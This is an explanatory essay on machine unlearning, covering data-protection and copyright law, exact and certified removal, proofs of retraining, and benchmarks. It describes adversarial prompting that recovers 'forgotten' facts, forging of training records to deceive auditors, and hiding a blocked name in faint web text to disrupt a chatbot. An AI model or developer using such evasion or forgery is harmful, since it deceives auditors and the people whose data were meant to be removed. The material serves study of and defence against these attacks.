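Hamburg's argument from tokens seems to apply equally to a text file on a disk. The file is also a row of numbers for single letters, and no single letter contains information about Mia Müller. The file is still personal data because a program can put the letters back in order. Hamburg replies that nobody can ever fully reconstruct a training set from a model. But if one prompt reliably produces Ms Müller's address, it hardly matters that most of the rest of the set is lost.

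The argument from effort is better. It uses the same legal test as the EDPB and differs mainly on the facts. The EDPB points out that people sometimes get personal data out of a model by accident, which takes no effort. It also counts inaccurate data that a model has inferred statistically as personal data, so an attacker need not verify what he gets. And in practice, a stalker who gets a telephone number from a chatbot can check it by dialing, without needing nine terabytes of training text.

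Hamburg's data protection authority advises organisations that run language models to add filters against extraction, although it doubts that the extracted records would be personal data. However, when Germany's federal data protection authority, the BfDI (2025), opened a consultation on AI models in July 2025, it stated that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data verbatim.

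The law firm VISCHER proposes a third answer in *Language models with and without personal data* (2024), which judges whether a model contains personal data from the standpoint of the people who write the prompts and have access to the output. The same file of parameters could then contain Susan's number for a former colleague who knows what to ask, but not for a company that uses the model to summarise invoices. This fits how the models behave, but it would leave Susan with a right that depends on who is using the model.

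### Influence and extraction

Even on the EDPB's view, the conclusion doesn't follow for everyone whose data went into training, because a model may contain one person's personal data but not another's.

The age classifier returns only an age group, and it probably memorised little from ordinary pictures of the man. If the company could show an authority that nobody could recover anyone's photographs from the model, or even work out whose photographs were in the training set, the model would be anonymous. The EDPB says that the GDPR does not apply to the operation of an anonymous model. The man could have his stored photographs deleted, but he would have no erasure claim against the parameters, even though they were set partly by training on those photographs.

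Unlearning researchers usually demand more than this. Their standard is a model retrained without the photographs, so that the photographs have no influence on it at all. But this standard is less strict in one respect, because it doesn't limit what queries can bring out, which is the subject of the EDPB's second test. If a chatbot retrained without Susan's records could still give out her number, a researcher would count that as successful unlearning, but an authority applying the EDPB's test might not be satisfied.

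The EDPB mentions unlearning by name only as a possible step within one of the voluntary measures that may help a developer justify its legitimate interest. It suggests letting people report that a model has memorised or repeated their data and explain how to reproduce this. The developer could then try suitable unlearning techniques. For models in use, the EDPB lists output filters and post-training techniques that "attempt to remove or suppress personal data". These are extra safeguards that may go beyond what the law requires, and the EDPB does not say in this list that they would satisfy a request under Article 17. It does say in the opinion that people can request deletion of data that a controller processed unlawfully, subject to that article's conditions.

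### California's answer

California has settled the second premise by statute. Under an amendment to its Consumer Privacy Act, in force since January 2025, personal information can exist in an AI system that is capable of outputting it. Like the EDPB's tests, this rule depends on what people can get out of the system, so a company can't object that its model holds only fragments of words.

The California Consumer Privacy Act gives consumers a right to delete only the information that a business has collected from them, and it excludes most publicly available information from its definition of personal information. A Californian can therefore ask a chatbot company to delete her own conversations, and an amendment to the Act gives her an argument for extending the request to a model that reproduces them. Her claim over a public web page that the company scraped is much weaker. The company has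 45 days to respond, and can extend this to 90. In Europe she would have a clearer right to have the data erased, but it would be harder to argue that this right covers the model.

### The Digital Omnibus

The EU has been negotiating the definition of personal data. The European Commission presented its Digital Omnibus on 19 November 2025 to cut administrative burdens and give businesses more legal certainty, according to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Proposes Revisions to GDPR and Other Digital Rules*. Under one amendment, information would have been personal data for a given organisation only if that organisation could identify the person by means it was likely to use.

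The Commission cited a Court of Justice ruling of September 2025 on pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor objected that the amendment narrowed the concept of personal data further than the court had, and might encourage controllers to look for loopholes. One possible loophole is that a company running someone else's model could say it has no means of identifying anyone in it, even if the developer does.

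The member states have so far resisted the new definition of personal data. IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* (2026) reports that a Council draft of 20 February removed it. The compromise text of 21 May also omitted it, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). In June the GDPR amendments were still before the Council, so the old definition still applied and the argument over it was unresolved.

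Another clause of the Commission's proposal covers sensitive data, such as data about health or religion, that a developer finds left over in a training set or a model. The developer would have to remove the data. If removal took disproportionate effort, the developer could instead suppress the data by preventing it from appearing in outputs or reaching third parties. In *The Digital Omnibus* (March 2026), the digital rights network EDRi, which wants the whole package rejected, still described the provisions on AI development as unresolved.

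### What exactly to erase

If an authority accepts that an erasure request applies to a model, someone must then decide which data the request covers. Bogen and colleagues give the example of a woman who wants her pictures removed from an image generator. The company could delete only the photographs that show her alone, or it could also delete family photographs, which show other people too, and perhaps every street scene in which she appears in the background. Finding them all may require face recognition, which makes mistakes. Deletion laws are often written for an easier case, such as deleting all the data belonging to one user account, but developers do not usually sort training data by the person it concerns.

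Inferences can also be hard to erase. Bogen and colleagues note that California's regulators treat an inference about someone as her personal information when a business uses it to build a profile of her. If a chatbot has inferred that a user is diabetic and saved this to a file, the company can delete the entry. But the model may also be able to draw the same inference again from her shopping list, in which case there is no saved inference to delete. Bogen and colleagues think output suppression may suit this case better, and they expect regulators would judge it by whether the company made a reasonable effort, for instance by having testers try to extract the information.

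Erasure is only one of the duties that unlearning might serve. Hutson, Whitney and Conrad, in *Forget Me Not?* (2026), an article in a Columbia law review, consider several others:

- **Lawful collection.** A company that should never have had certain data could use unlearning to undo their effect.
- **Purpose limitation and data minimisation.** The law expects controllers to use data only for the purpose they collected them for, and no more data than they need. Unlearning could take out data that have outlived their purpose.
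- **Correction.** False data about a person would have to go before the right data could replace them.
- **Objection and withdrawal of consent.** Here the person wants the use of her data to stop, whether or not the model ever repeats them.

They conclude that unlearning often meets these obligations formally without achieving the law's purpose. A model can match one trained without the data and still retain patterns that shape how it represents the person, who has no control over them. They also cite work by Chen and colleagues showing that differences between the original and the unlearned model can reveal information about the deleted data. Someone who kept a copy of the original model could therefore learn more about the man with the ten photographs because he had asked the company to erase them.

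Hutson and colleagues nonetheless want regulators to use unlearning alongside other remedies. Providers would use exact or certified methods for legally significant requests, where they may have to justify themselves in an audit, and filters and prompts for day-to-day problems. This division of labour is sensible, but nobody can yet afford to run the exact methods on the largest models for each request.

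### What providers do when asked

Chatbot companies mostly offer measures that do not change the model. Under OpenAI's policy in 2025, a ChatGPT conversation disappeared from a user's account as soon as the user deleted it, and the company erased its own copy within 30 days unless it had a legal or security reason to keep it. That legal exception applied from May to September, when an American court hearing copyright claims by the *New York Times* and others required OpenAI to preserve chat logs that it would otherwise have deleted.

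Deleting a stored chat removes it from a database and keeps it out of the company's future training sets, but it does not change a model that has already trained on the chat.

Users can also exclude their conversations from future training, for example through a setting that OpenAI provides. When Anthropic introduced a similar choice for its consumer chatbot in August 2025, it explained that switching training off later would not affect training runs already under way or models already trained. Exclusion can eventually amount to removal if the company trains its next model from scratch without the chats and retires the old one. This is roughly the batch retraining Liu proposed, on a schedule the company sets. If the company instead continues training the old model, what it learned from the chats may carry over.

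People who have never used a chatbot have no account data to delete, but since 2023 OpenAI has offered a form for asking it to keep their personal data out of ChatGPT's answers. The form asked for prompts that made the model mention them, much as the EDPB would later suggest, and OpenAI said it would balance privacy against the public's interest in information. The company also says it trains its models to refuse requests for private information about people. Both measures suppress the data, although the training changes the model's parameters.

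In late 2024, users found that ChatGPT stopped with an error message whenever it was about to write the name "David Mayer". A few other names had the same effect, including Guido Scorza's. Scorza, a board member of the Italian data protection authority, had reportedly made a right-to-be-forgotten request. OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged Mayer's name by mistake, and lifted the block. The answers stopped mid-sentence, which suggests that a filter outside the model cut them off as the model began to write the name.

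A name filter is the crudest form of suppression. It hides everything about a person, including what he would like people to know, and does the same to everyone who shares his name. It also means that anyone could stop the chatbot from summarising a web page by putting a blocked name on it in faint type. The filter may still have been better than nothing for Scorza, and it arrived sooner than a retrained model would have. But none of these measures removes a person's data from a model that is already in use.

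### Orders to delete the whole model

Regulators can avoid the technical problem by ordering the company to destroy the model, a remedy American lawyers call algorithmic disgorgement. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices in the United States, has used it repeatedly on the principle that a company should not keep what it built with data it had no right to use.

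| Company | Date | What the FTC objected to | What had to go, besides the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica | December 2019 | Deceiving Facebook users in order to harvest their data | Algorithms and other work that came from the data |
| Everalbum, a photo storage app | January 2021 (final in May) | Misleading users about face recognition and keeping the photographs of people who had closed their accounts | Face recognition models developed with users' photographs |
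| WW International, formerly Weight Watchers | March 2022 | Collecting young children's data without parental consent | Algorithms derived from the children's data |
| Ring, a maker of home cameras | May 2023 | Letting staff view customers' private videos and training algorithms on videos without consent | Models and algorithms derived from videos that it had reviewed unlawfully |
| Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain | December 2023 | Using face recognition that wrongly marked customers as shoplifters | Models and algorithms developed from the images |

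Everalbum's case is close to that of the man with the photographs. Its users had closed their accounts and expected their pictures to disappear, and the FTC saw that deleting the files would leave the company with what it had learned from them. Unlike gradient ascent, destroying the model is certain to remove what it learned from those pictures, but it also removes what the model learned from everyone else's. That loss was bearable for a photo app, but it would be far greater for a large language model, which none of these orders concerned. Bogen and colleagues think it would be extreme to read even the GDPR as requiring a company to erase an entire model because of one person's request.

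European authorities have similar powers. According to the EDPB, an authority that finds unlawful training can impose a fine, restrict the use of the data, or order the developer to erase the unlawfully processed part of the dataset. If that is not possible, the authority may order the developer to erase the whole dataset, the model, or both, as long as the measure is proportionate. It can consider whether the developer could remedy the violation another way, such as by retraining. Hutson and colleagues would also make American remedies proportionate, from targeted unlearning for lesser violations to deletion of the model for grave ones.

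The EDPB and Hamburg also disagree on whether training a model unlawfully can make another company's use of it unlawful. Hamburg holds that it cannot, since only the developer committed the violation. The EDPB thinks it may if the model still contains personal data, and expects the second company to check where the model came from.

In the last case in the table, the FTC's main complaint was that Rite Aid's face recognition system made mistakes, and was more likely to make them in areas where Black or Asian people were the largest group than in areas where white people were. That does not look much like a withdrawal of data. A developer with the same problem might have tried to correct the model, but the FTC had Rite Aid delete it and banned the company from using face recognition for surveillance for five years.

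## What would show that data has been removed

Suppose the company tells the man that his ten photographs no longer influence the age classifier. He can't check this by showing the classifier his face, because a model retrained without the photographs would probably get his age right too. A developer who corrects a model can at least test whether the fault is still there.

Liu notes that access revocation may require proof of unlearning, but he thinks corrections can do without it. Wang and colleagues assume that a developer who wants a good model may be tempted to keep the influence of withdrawn data that improve it. They also assume that a data owner might submit doctored data or request deletions to make the model worse.

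The strongest evidence that data has been removed comes from training procedures that guarantee removal by design, and the weakest comes from tests of how the finished model behaves. For large language models, the available evidence is mostly limited to these behavioral tests.

### Training in shards

The best-known exact method is SISA (Sharded, Isolated, Sliced and Aggregated training), which Bourtoule and colleagues published in 2021. The company with the age classifier could use it like this:

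1. It divides its 10,000 photographs at random into 20 shards of 500 and records where each one goes.
2. It trains a separate sub-model on each shard. Within a shard, it adds the photographs in ten slices of 50 and saves a copy of the parameters before each new slice.
3. To estimate somebody's age, it shows the picture to all 20 sub-models and combines their answers, for example by majority vote.
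4. When somebody withdraws a photograph, it goes back to the copy saved before that photograph's slice and trains that one sub-model again from there, without the photograph.

The other 19 sub-models never saw the photograph, so they can stay as they are. In Liu's words, "the algorithm is the proof".

One deletion affects a twentieth of the sub-models, and the saved copies reduce the retraining further. If every slice takes equally long to train and the photograph is equally likely to be in any of them, the company repeats an average of 5.5 of the ten slices, or a little under 3% of the whole training run.

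The saving shrinks as deletions add up. With N equal shards, a given shard escapes one random deletion with probability 1 − 1/N, and it escapes k of them with probability (1 − 1/N)^k. The expected share of shards that the company has to retrain is therefore:

1 − (1 − 1/N)^k

| Random deletions (k) | 20 shards of 500 photographs | 100 shards of 100 photographs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% |
| 10 | 40% | 10% |
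| 20 | 64% | 18% |
| 100 | over 99% | 63% |

The man's ten photographs, if assigned to shards at random, would affect eight of the 20 sub-models on average. The company could have limited this to one sub-model by putting all the pictures of each person in the same shard, provided it knew who was in them.

With more shards, each deletion requires less retraining, but each sub-model learns from fewer examples. A network trained on only 100 faces will estimate ages poorly, and combining the votes of 100 such networks only partly corrects this. The problem is worse for language models, which get much of their ability from training one very large network on a lot of text. Liu thinks this is a reason against sharding them, though he wonders whether engineers could train large models separately and then merge their parameters.

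The formula can also be used to evaluate Liu's proposal to collect requests and retrain periodically. Suppose eight people a month each withdraw one photograph. If the company has 20 shards and handles requests monthly, it retrains about 34% of its sub-models each time, which adds up to about four full training runs a year. If it handles them once a year instead, the 96 requests affect over 99% of the shards, and it needs about one full run.

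Waiting takes a quarter as much retraining, but sharding then saves no work, and the company could have trained one better model on all its data instead. Sharding is worth the loss of accuracy only when requests are rare or the deadline is short, as with the one-month limit on answering erasure requests. A chatbot company with thousands of requests a month would have to retrain all 20 shards on either schedule.

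### Certified removal

Certified removal, which Guo and colleagues defined in 2019, offers a statistical guarantee instead of an exact one. The distribution of models after unlearning only has to be close to the distribution that retraining would give. Let D be the training data, x the withdrawn example, A the training procedure and M the removal procedure. Then for every set T of possible models:

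e^(−ε) · Pr[A(D without x) ∈ T] ≤ Pr[M(A(D), D, x) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D without x) ∈ T]

T can stand for any property an inspector might look for, such as giving one of the man's photographs the label "over 70". Suppose 10% of retrained models have this property. If ε is 0.1, between about 9% and 11% of the unlearned models have it, so an inspector who finds it learns almost nothing about whether the photograph left a trace. If ε is 3, as many as 95% of the unlearned models could have it, so the guarantee is weak. An ε of zero means exact unlearning. Many versions of the guarantee also allow a small additional error, δ.

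Guo and colleagues' method is for linear models. It calculates a single step that moves the parameters nearly to where retraining without the removed data would have put them. Random noise added during the original training hides the small error that remains.

The inequality comes from differential privacy, a standard for procedures whose results hardly depend on any one person's data. To train a network this way, a program limits the size of each example's gradient and adds noise, which masks any single example's contribution. The trained model satisfies the inequality even if M does nothing. Liu calls differential privacy a strictly stronger requirement than unlearning because it also covers adding data. The company could tell the man that there is nothing to unlearn. He may find that hard to accept if he has just withdrawn his consent and the company keeps using the same model.

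Each further request weakens the guarantee. In Guo and colleagues' method, the errors from successive steps add up until the noise can no longer hide them and the company has to retrain. For guarantees in the style of differential privacy, Liu says that the loss grows at best with the square root of the number of requests. Leaving constants aside, an ε of 0.1 for one request becomes about 1 after 100 requests, which allows a rare property to be up to 2.7 times as common. After 10,000 requests, ε is about 10 and the property could be over 22,000 times as common. A company with a certificate therefore still has to retrain periodically, though it can use the certificate to work out how long it may wait.

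Many of these results hold only for convex losses, where training cannot get stuck at a solution that is worse than the best one, and the loss of a deep network is not convex. The noise can also make a model much less accurate, sometimes more so for some groups of people than for others. It is also unclear who should decide how small ε must be. The EDPB requires the likelihood of extraction to be "insignificant", a term that does not set a numerical limit.

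### Forged training records

Both kinds of guarantee depend on the company having run the procedure, and the man has only the company's word that it did. An auditor can't confirm this by inspecting the finished parameters, because different datasets can produce the same ones. Researchers call it forging when someone exploits this on purpose.

Liu's simplest example is a straight line. The points (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 6) all lie on y = 2x. A program that fits a line to them finds a slope of 2 with or without the middle point, so nobody can tell from the slope whether that point was in the data.

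Neural networks offer more room for this because each training step uses only the average gradient of a batch. Wang and colleagues describe an attack in which a dishonest developer keeps drawing batches from the retained data until one gives nearly the same average gradient as a batch that contained the withdrawn example. With 256 examples, one of them withdrawn, and batches of ten, the developer has about 2.7 × 10^17 batches to choose from. The resulting training record omits the man's photographs but leads to almost the same parameters as before, so the developer could submit it to an auditor and leave the model unchanged.

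The man can have a valid complaint even if other data could have produced the same parameters. He has none in the case of the straight line, since honest retraining would give the same line. For the network, though, the developer used his photographs to choose the batches that imitate them, and an honest random draw would almost never produce that sequence. This is a good reason to define unlearning by the distribution of models that a procedure produces, even though an auditor sees only one of them.

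Wang and colleagues cite work from 2023 showing that, under certain conditions, nobody can forge a batch exactly, even with full control over the random choices. Approximate forgeries remain possible. Liu concludes that even exact unlearning may be impossible to audit from the parameters alone, and that lawmakers should consider this before creating a right that nobody can enforce. He adds that if the goal is only for the model to do badly on a given set of faces, an auditor can easily check that. This would be the wrong test for the man's request.

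### Proving that the retraining took place

If nobody can tell from the model's parameters whether the data has been removed, the company has to prove what procedure it followed. Wang and colleagues' system, zkUnlearner, does this with zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic way to show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. This lets the company keep its model and other people's photographs secret.

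1. The company publishes commitments to its dataset and its model. A commitment works like a sealed envelope, in that it fixes the contents without showing them.
2. The man tells the company privately which photographs to drop. The company sets their entries to zero in its table of bits and publishes a commitment to the table, which he checks and signs.
3. The company retrains with those photographs masked out and publishes a commitment to the new model.
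4. It supplies a proof that the new model results from the prescribed training steps on the committed data with the committed mask.

When a later request comes in, the system combines the new table with the old one so that every earlier zero stays zero and the company cannot quietly bring the man's photographs back.

To prevent forging, the company must choose its batches with a random function whose output it can't influence and anyone can verify. In the 256-example case, the company can then use only the 26 batches drawn for each pass through the data. Wang and colleagues argue that this makes a forgery far less likely, but they don't determine how small the probability is.

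Near-duplicates remain a problem. If a friend of the man uploaded almost the same picture, even honest retraining will use it, and the model may turn out much as if the man's own copy had stayed in. The system can flag retained examples whose gradients are very close to those of the withdrawn one, but deciding what to do about them is harder. Deleting the friend's picture might infringe the friend's rights, and people could abuse a rule requiring such deletions to get other people's data removed.

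A valid proof shows that the committed model came from the prescribed training without the marked photographs. It doesn't show that the company has no other copy of the old model, or that the public is using the new one. It also doesn't limit what the new model can infer about the man from other data.

The system covers only exact unlearning, so producing the proof also adds to the time spent retraining. Wang and colleagues timed the proof for a single training step, with a batch of 50 examples, on a network with four inputs, four hidden neurons and four outputs. Producing the proof took 0.94 seconds and checking it took 0.2 seconds. The time to produce a proof grows in proportion to the number of steps, and training even a small image classifier takes many thousands of steps on millions of parameters.

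### Membership inference and the 2023 challenge

The remaining kinds of evidence come from the model's behaviour. Some researchers ask data owners to plant a hidden mark in their data before handing it over, and later check whether the model still reacts to the mark. Wang and colleagues consider this method unreliable because it can be forged. The method also helps only people who expected to want their data back.

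Membership inference needs no such preparation. It means guessing from a model's behaviour whether a particular example was in its training data. The simplest version uses the loss, which tends to be lower for examples the model was trained on. For the man's photograph with the wrong label "over 70", a model trained on it might give that label a probability of 0.9 (a loss of about 0.1), and a model not trained on it might give 0.02 (a loss of about 3.9). An attacker who guesses "member" whenever the loss is below 1 will usually be right. But this doesn't work for the man's ordinary photographs, because the model memorised almost nothing from them.

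A Stanford student paper by Mou explains that such attacks generally fail on a language model's original training data because the dataset is vast and the model usually trains on each text only once. Forget sets are small, and unlearning methods go over them several times, which gives an attacker a much better chance.

The NeurIPS competition of 2023 turned this kind of attack into a score. Each team's method had to produce 512 unlearned models from different random seeds, and the organisers secretly held 512 models retrained without the forget set. For each withdrawn photograph, an attacker tried to tell from the models' outputs which group each model belonged to. The organisers converted the attacker's success into an "empirical ε", which in simplified form is:

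empirical ε = ln(share of unlearned models it identifies correctly / share of retrained models it mistakes for unlearned ones)

If the attacker correctly identifies 60% of the unlearned models and mistakes 40% of the retrained ones for unlearned models, the result, ε, is ln(60/40), or about 0.4. If both shares are 50%, the attacker is only guessing, and ε is zero. The organisers gave more points for a smaller ε and combined the points for all the photographs into one score.

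Liu reports that retrained models scored about 0.19, the winning method about 0.12, and simple gradient ascent about 0.06. Even retrained models score below the maximum, presumably because the attacker can pick the cut-off that best separates two finite groups. Many of the best methods added noise to the parameters or reset some of them to fresh values, then trained the model further on the retain set.

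The empirical ε has the same form as the ε of certified removal, but it is much weaker evidence because the competition measured only what one attacker found out. A better attacker might have found out more, whereas a certificate limits what any attacker can find out. The models were also all small image classifiers, so the scores are of little practical use to anyone who wants text removed from a chatbot.

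### Invented authors and impatient owners

Hardly anyone can afford to retrain a large language model just for comparison. TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning), a test that Maini and colleagues introduced in 2024, avoids this by using 200 invented authors, with 20 questions and answers about each. Researchers train an existing model further on all 4,000 and then apply an unlearning method to make it forget two, ten or twenty of the authors. They can make a reference model cheaply by training the same starting model only on the questions and answers about the remaining authors.

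The main score, forget quality, compares the two models' answers about the forgotten authors. For each question, the researchers calculate a truth ratio, which is roughly the probability the model gives to wrong answers divided by the probability it gives to a paraphrase of the right one. The ratio is low for a model that has learned the answer and closer to 1 for a model that was never trained on the author. Forget quality is the p-value from a statistical test of whether both models' ratios could come from the same distribution.

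A score near 1 means that the test found no difference, which is weaker than showing that there is none. With two forgotten authors there are only 40 questions, so the widest gap between the two distributions could reach about 30 percentage points before the test detected a difference at the usual 5% level.

MUSE, which Shi and colleagues published in the same year, uses real news articles and Harry Potter books, and separates what data owners want from what the companies running the models want. Owners want the model to stop reciting their text, stop answering questions from it, and give no sign that it was ever in the training data. Companies want the model to stay useful for everything else and the method to handle large requests and many requests in a row. Shi and colleagues tried eight methods, and only one avoided serious leaks under membership inference.

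A model may still answer questions about a news story after an article about it has been removed, since it may also have been trained on another newspaper's coverage of the same events. Membership inference, which tests whether particular text was used in training, comes closer to addressing a complaint about consent, though an owner can more easily check whether the model reproduces her text.

Both tests use fixed questions, but *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* points out that a real attacker who knows which method the developer used can adapt. The paper also notes that no standard test reliably distinguishes suppression from forgetting.

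### Recovering forgotten authors

In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft examined how reliable a good forget-quality score is against such an attacker. They trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model on all 200 TOFU authors, then applied six unlearning methods. Microsoft's research blog presented the work as *Forgotten, or just hidden?* in November 2026.

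Two of the methods act through the prompt and leave the parameters unchanged. These methods had forget quality scores of 0.27 and 0.41 when there were two authors to forget, but both scores fell almost to zero when there were twenty. The other four methods change the parameters. NPO and SimNPO train the model away from the right answers, AltPO also rewards plausible alternatives, and RMU disrupts the model's internal activity when the forgotten authors come up.

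Gupta and colleagues then tried to recover the facts about the two forgotten authors from these four models. Another language model reworded or reframed each of the 40 questions in eight general ways, and revised its attempts when they failed. A separate judge model compared each answer with the right one and gave it a leakage score between 0 and 1. A score above 0.2 counted as a recovery.

| Model | Forget quality (two authors) | Recovery rate |
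|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% |
| Without unlearning | – | 87.5% |

The last row is for what Gupta and colleagues call the "unprotected base model", apparently the one trained on all the authors before any unlearning. The best of the four methods lowered the recovery rate by less than 15 percentage points.

A score based on membership inference, which should be close to zero, ranged from about −30 for RMU to +29 for NPO. SimNPO came closest, at about 4, so it looked best on both standard scores, but it still revealed about three-quarters of the answers.

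When Gupta and colleagues translated the questions into seven other languages, only about 3% of the answers counted as leaks. They warn against comparing this directly with the other figures, because they used no adversarial prompts and measured leakage by how many words an answer shared with the reference. That measure might miss a correct answer in another script, which could partly explain why they found no leaks in Arabic, Hindi or Japanese.

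A human checked ten of the judge's decisions and agreed with seven. In one of the three disagreements, the model said an author's father was an architect and his mother a journalist. The correct answer was a florist and a game developer, but the judge still gave the response a leakage score of 0.74. In another, the model revealed the right answer, but the judge scored it just below the threshold. Ten hand-picked cases are too few to correct the percentages, but two of the three errors made the models appear to leak more than they did.

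Some right answers may also be guesses. Gupta and colleagues' leading example of a recovered fact is that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, one of the forgotten authors, was born in Kuwait City. A model with no training data about him might well have given the same answer. But guessing can't explain why another model reproduced, almost word for word, a whole sentence about how the second forgotten author's parents had influenced his writing.

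Other research suggests that tests can make removal look either less or more complete than it is. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) warns that tests often feed new information into the model, so a "recovered" fact may have come from the test. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) finds that a model can infer a fact that seems erased from related facts it has kept, though a retrained model might be able to do the same.

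Researchers in a programme run by Anthropic avoided the problem of leading prompts by comparing the probabilities that models gave each possible answer. According to Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026), 14 of 23 models that had supposedly unlearned knowledge about cyberattacks still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they could originally answer.

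The most useful comparison for the invented authors would be with the reference model that never learned about the two who were to be forgotten. If the judge marked 20% of that model's answers to the same prompts as right, most of what Gupta and colleagues recovered must have survived unlearning. If it marked 70% as right, it would mostly have been counting lucky guesses.

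## Requests to withdraw copyrighted works

Suppose a songwriter finds out that a company has trained a language model on her lyrics. She may want them removed from the model because nobody asked her permission. She may not mind the training but object when the model reproduces them. Or she may want money. Retraining the model without the lyrics would remove them, and filtering its outputs might stop it from reproducing them, but neither would get her paid.

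Copyright has no general counterpart to the GDPR's right to erasure, so unlike the man with the ten photographs, she can't withdraw her work just because she has changed her mind. She has to show that the company did something with it that only she may do or permit.

### Training copies, the model and its output

Copyright protects expression, such as the particular words of a lyric or the lines of a drawing, but not the facts or ideas in it, so anyone may write about a school for wizards. Authors' exclusive rights include copying and adapting their works.

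A company makes its first copies when it downloads works and feeds them to the training program. In the United States, fair use may excuse this copying. Courts weigh the purpose of the use (especially whether it is "transformative"), the nature of the work, how much of it the company took, and the effect on the work's market. Bogen and colleagues note that in the most similar earlier cases, courts accepted intermediate copies made to produce something new. The European Union instead has an exception for text and data mining, which lets people copy works to analyse them, though rights holders can opt out of commercial mining.

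Outputs are riskier for the company because courts are less likely to accept a near-copy as fair use unless it parodies the original or comments on it.

The trained model is the most disputed case. If its parameters hold a lyric in some form, the model may itself be a copy of the lyric, and so may every duplicate of the model. A songwriter who wants her lyric removed from the model has a strong claim only if the training was unlawful or the model counts as a copy. If only the output infringes, a court can prohibit that output without ordering changes to the model.

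### Spiderman, Mickey Mouse and substantial similarity

An output can infringe copyright without being identical to the original. Under American law, it infringes if somebody copied the work and the result is "substantially similar" in its expression. Developers would like to express this test as a numerical threshold, such as a share of matching words or pixels above which a filter blocks the output.

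Bogen and colleagues argue that this cannot be done. The courts' tests are subjective, and no simple formula fits all kinds of work. Copying a colour scheme may be a problem with one picture but not with another. A method that suppresses imitations of one drawing of Mickey Mouse may miss imitations of a different drawing. Fair use also depends on what people do with an output, which a filter cannot tell from the picture alone. The same picture of Spider-Man might be lawful in a parody and unlawful on a lunchbox.

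Removing copyrighted works from the training data does not guarantee that a model will stop reproducing the characters in them. If a company deletes every in-copyright image of Spiderman it can find and retrains its image generator, the model may well generate him again. The remaining photographs may still show people in Spiderman costumes at Halloween, and the model can combine what it learned from other pictures. The company could also remove everything to do with comic books, spiders, red and blue, and the human form, but Bogen and colleagues give this as an example of going too far, since it would remove much more than Spiderman.

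They also give the real example of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, which let others reuse a work on certain terms. The training data include no unlicensed, in-copyright images of Mickey Mouse, but they include people's own photographs, for instance from Disney World. Given the prompt "Mickey Mouse", the model draws a recognisable one. For Disney's purposes, CommonCanvas is roughly the retrained model that unlearning aims to imitate, and Disney could still object to its output. The licences are little help because a tourist can license her photograph but not the character in it.

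A company might try to use retraining as a defence instead. Independent creation does not infringe copyright, so if a model retrained without an artist's work still produces something similar, the company could argue that her work did not cause the resemblance. Bogen and colleagues find this argument tempting but wrong. Other copies or adaptations of her work may remain in the training data, as the Disney World photographs did. If the retrained model draws something different, that is also weak evidence that her work caused the resemblance, because two training runs on identical data can give models that answer the same prompt differently.

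### The Harry Potter experiment

In *Who's Harry Potter?* (October 2023), Eldan and Russinovich tried to remove the Harry Potter books from a Llama 2 model. This is the best-known attempt to make a language model forget a copyrighted work. According to Liu, they used GPT-4 to generate plausible alternatives to the original text, in which Harry might study baking instead of magic, and then trained the model further on these alternatives.

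The results looked impressive. The original model completed "Harry Potter's two best friends are" with Ron Weasley and Hermione Granger, while the new one completed it with a talking cat and a dragon. The new model also described Harry Potter as a British actor, writer and director.

Other researchers soon found gaps in the removal. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) reports that asking in Russian was enough to get the model to reply, also in Russian, that Harry Potter was a fictional character from the novels of the English writer J. K. Rowling. *The Boy Who Survived* (2024) describes the removal in its subtitle as "harder than reported".

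The English answers also differed from what a model never trained on the books would produce. In examples from *The Frontier of Data Erasure* (2024), the model attributed *Harry Potter and the Chamber of Secrets* to one Chris Moriarty, stated that Rowling had not written the Harry Potter series and, in reply to a slightly different question, stated that no such series existed. A model that lacked the information would have had no basis for denying it.

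Prompts and filters can produce similar effects without changing the model's parameters. *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* (2024) tested them on the same task and counted it as a success when a Llama 2 model claimed never to have heard of a device for time travel.

The experiment was poorly suited to a copyright complaint because it targeted facts about the story, such as who Harry's friends are. Stating these facts hardly infringes anything, and a model retrained without the novels would probably have learned them from reviews and fan sites. A publisher has much better grounds to object if the model recites pages of the books.

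### One song in 147 documents

Jha, Allouah and colleagues address this narrower complaint in *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (2026). Their benchmark, CleanSlate, published in August 2026, covers 4,616 songs from the Billboard Hot 100 charts of 1970 to 2025 and 50 books, most of them from Project Gutenberg, a library of mainly public-domain texts. The model should stop reproducing a chosen work word for word but still be able to answer questions about it. One of the 12,088 questions asks where the Dursleys make Harry Potter sleep.

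Earlier tests supplied the forget set. In practice, a rights holder names a song, and somebody has to work out which training text to give to the unlearning method. Jha and colleagues call this step forget set curation. It is difficult because of the song's corpus footprint, their term for all the places in the training data that could help a model continue the lyric.

Jha and colleagues use Rick Astley's "Never Gonna Give You Up" as their main example. Its words appear on lyrics sites, but also in a Python file on GitHub, a *Baltimore Sun* report on a flash mob, a restaurant review and a collection of pickup lines. The researchers searched a collection of text that developers use in the later stages of training and measured coverage, the share of the song's words that fall within a matching run of at least a given length. Coverage was 94.2% for runs of five words or more and 56.4% for runs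 of 25 words or more. The matches came from at least 147 documents.

The lyrics of new songs also spread quickly online. Morgan Wallen released "Smile" on December 31, 2024, and a web snapshot from January 2025 already contained all of its lyrics in runs of 50 words.

Some of the training text that matches a song may be older than the song. "Red Terror" by The Weeknd came out after the training collection's cut-off date, yet about 20% of it matched the collection in runs of seven words or more, because it quotes a poem from 1910. Deleting the poem at the songwriter's request would remove someone else's work.

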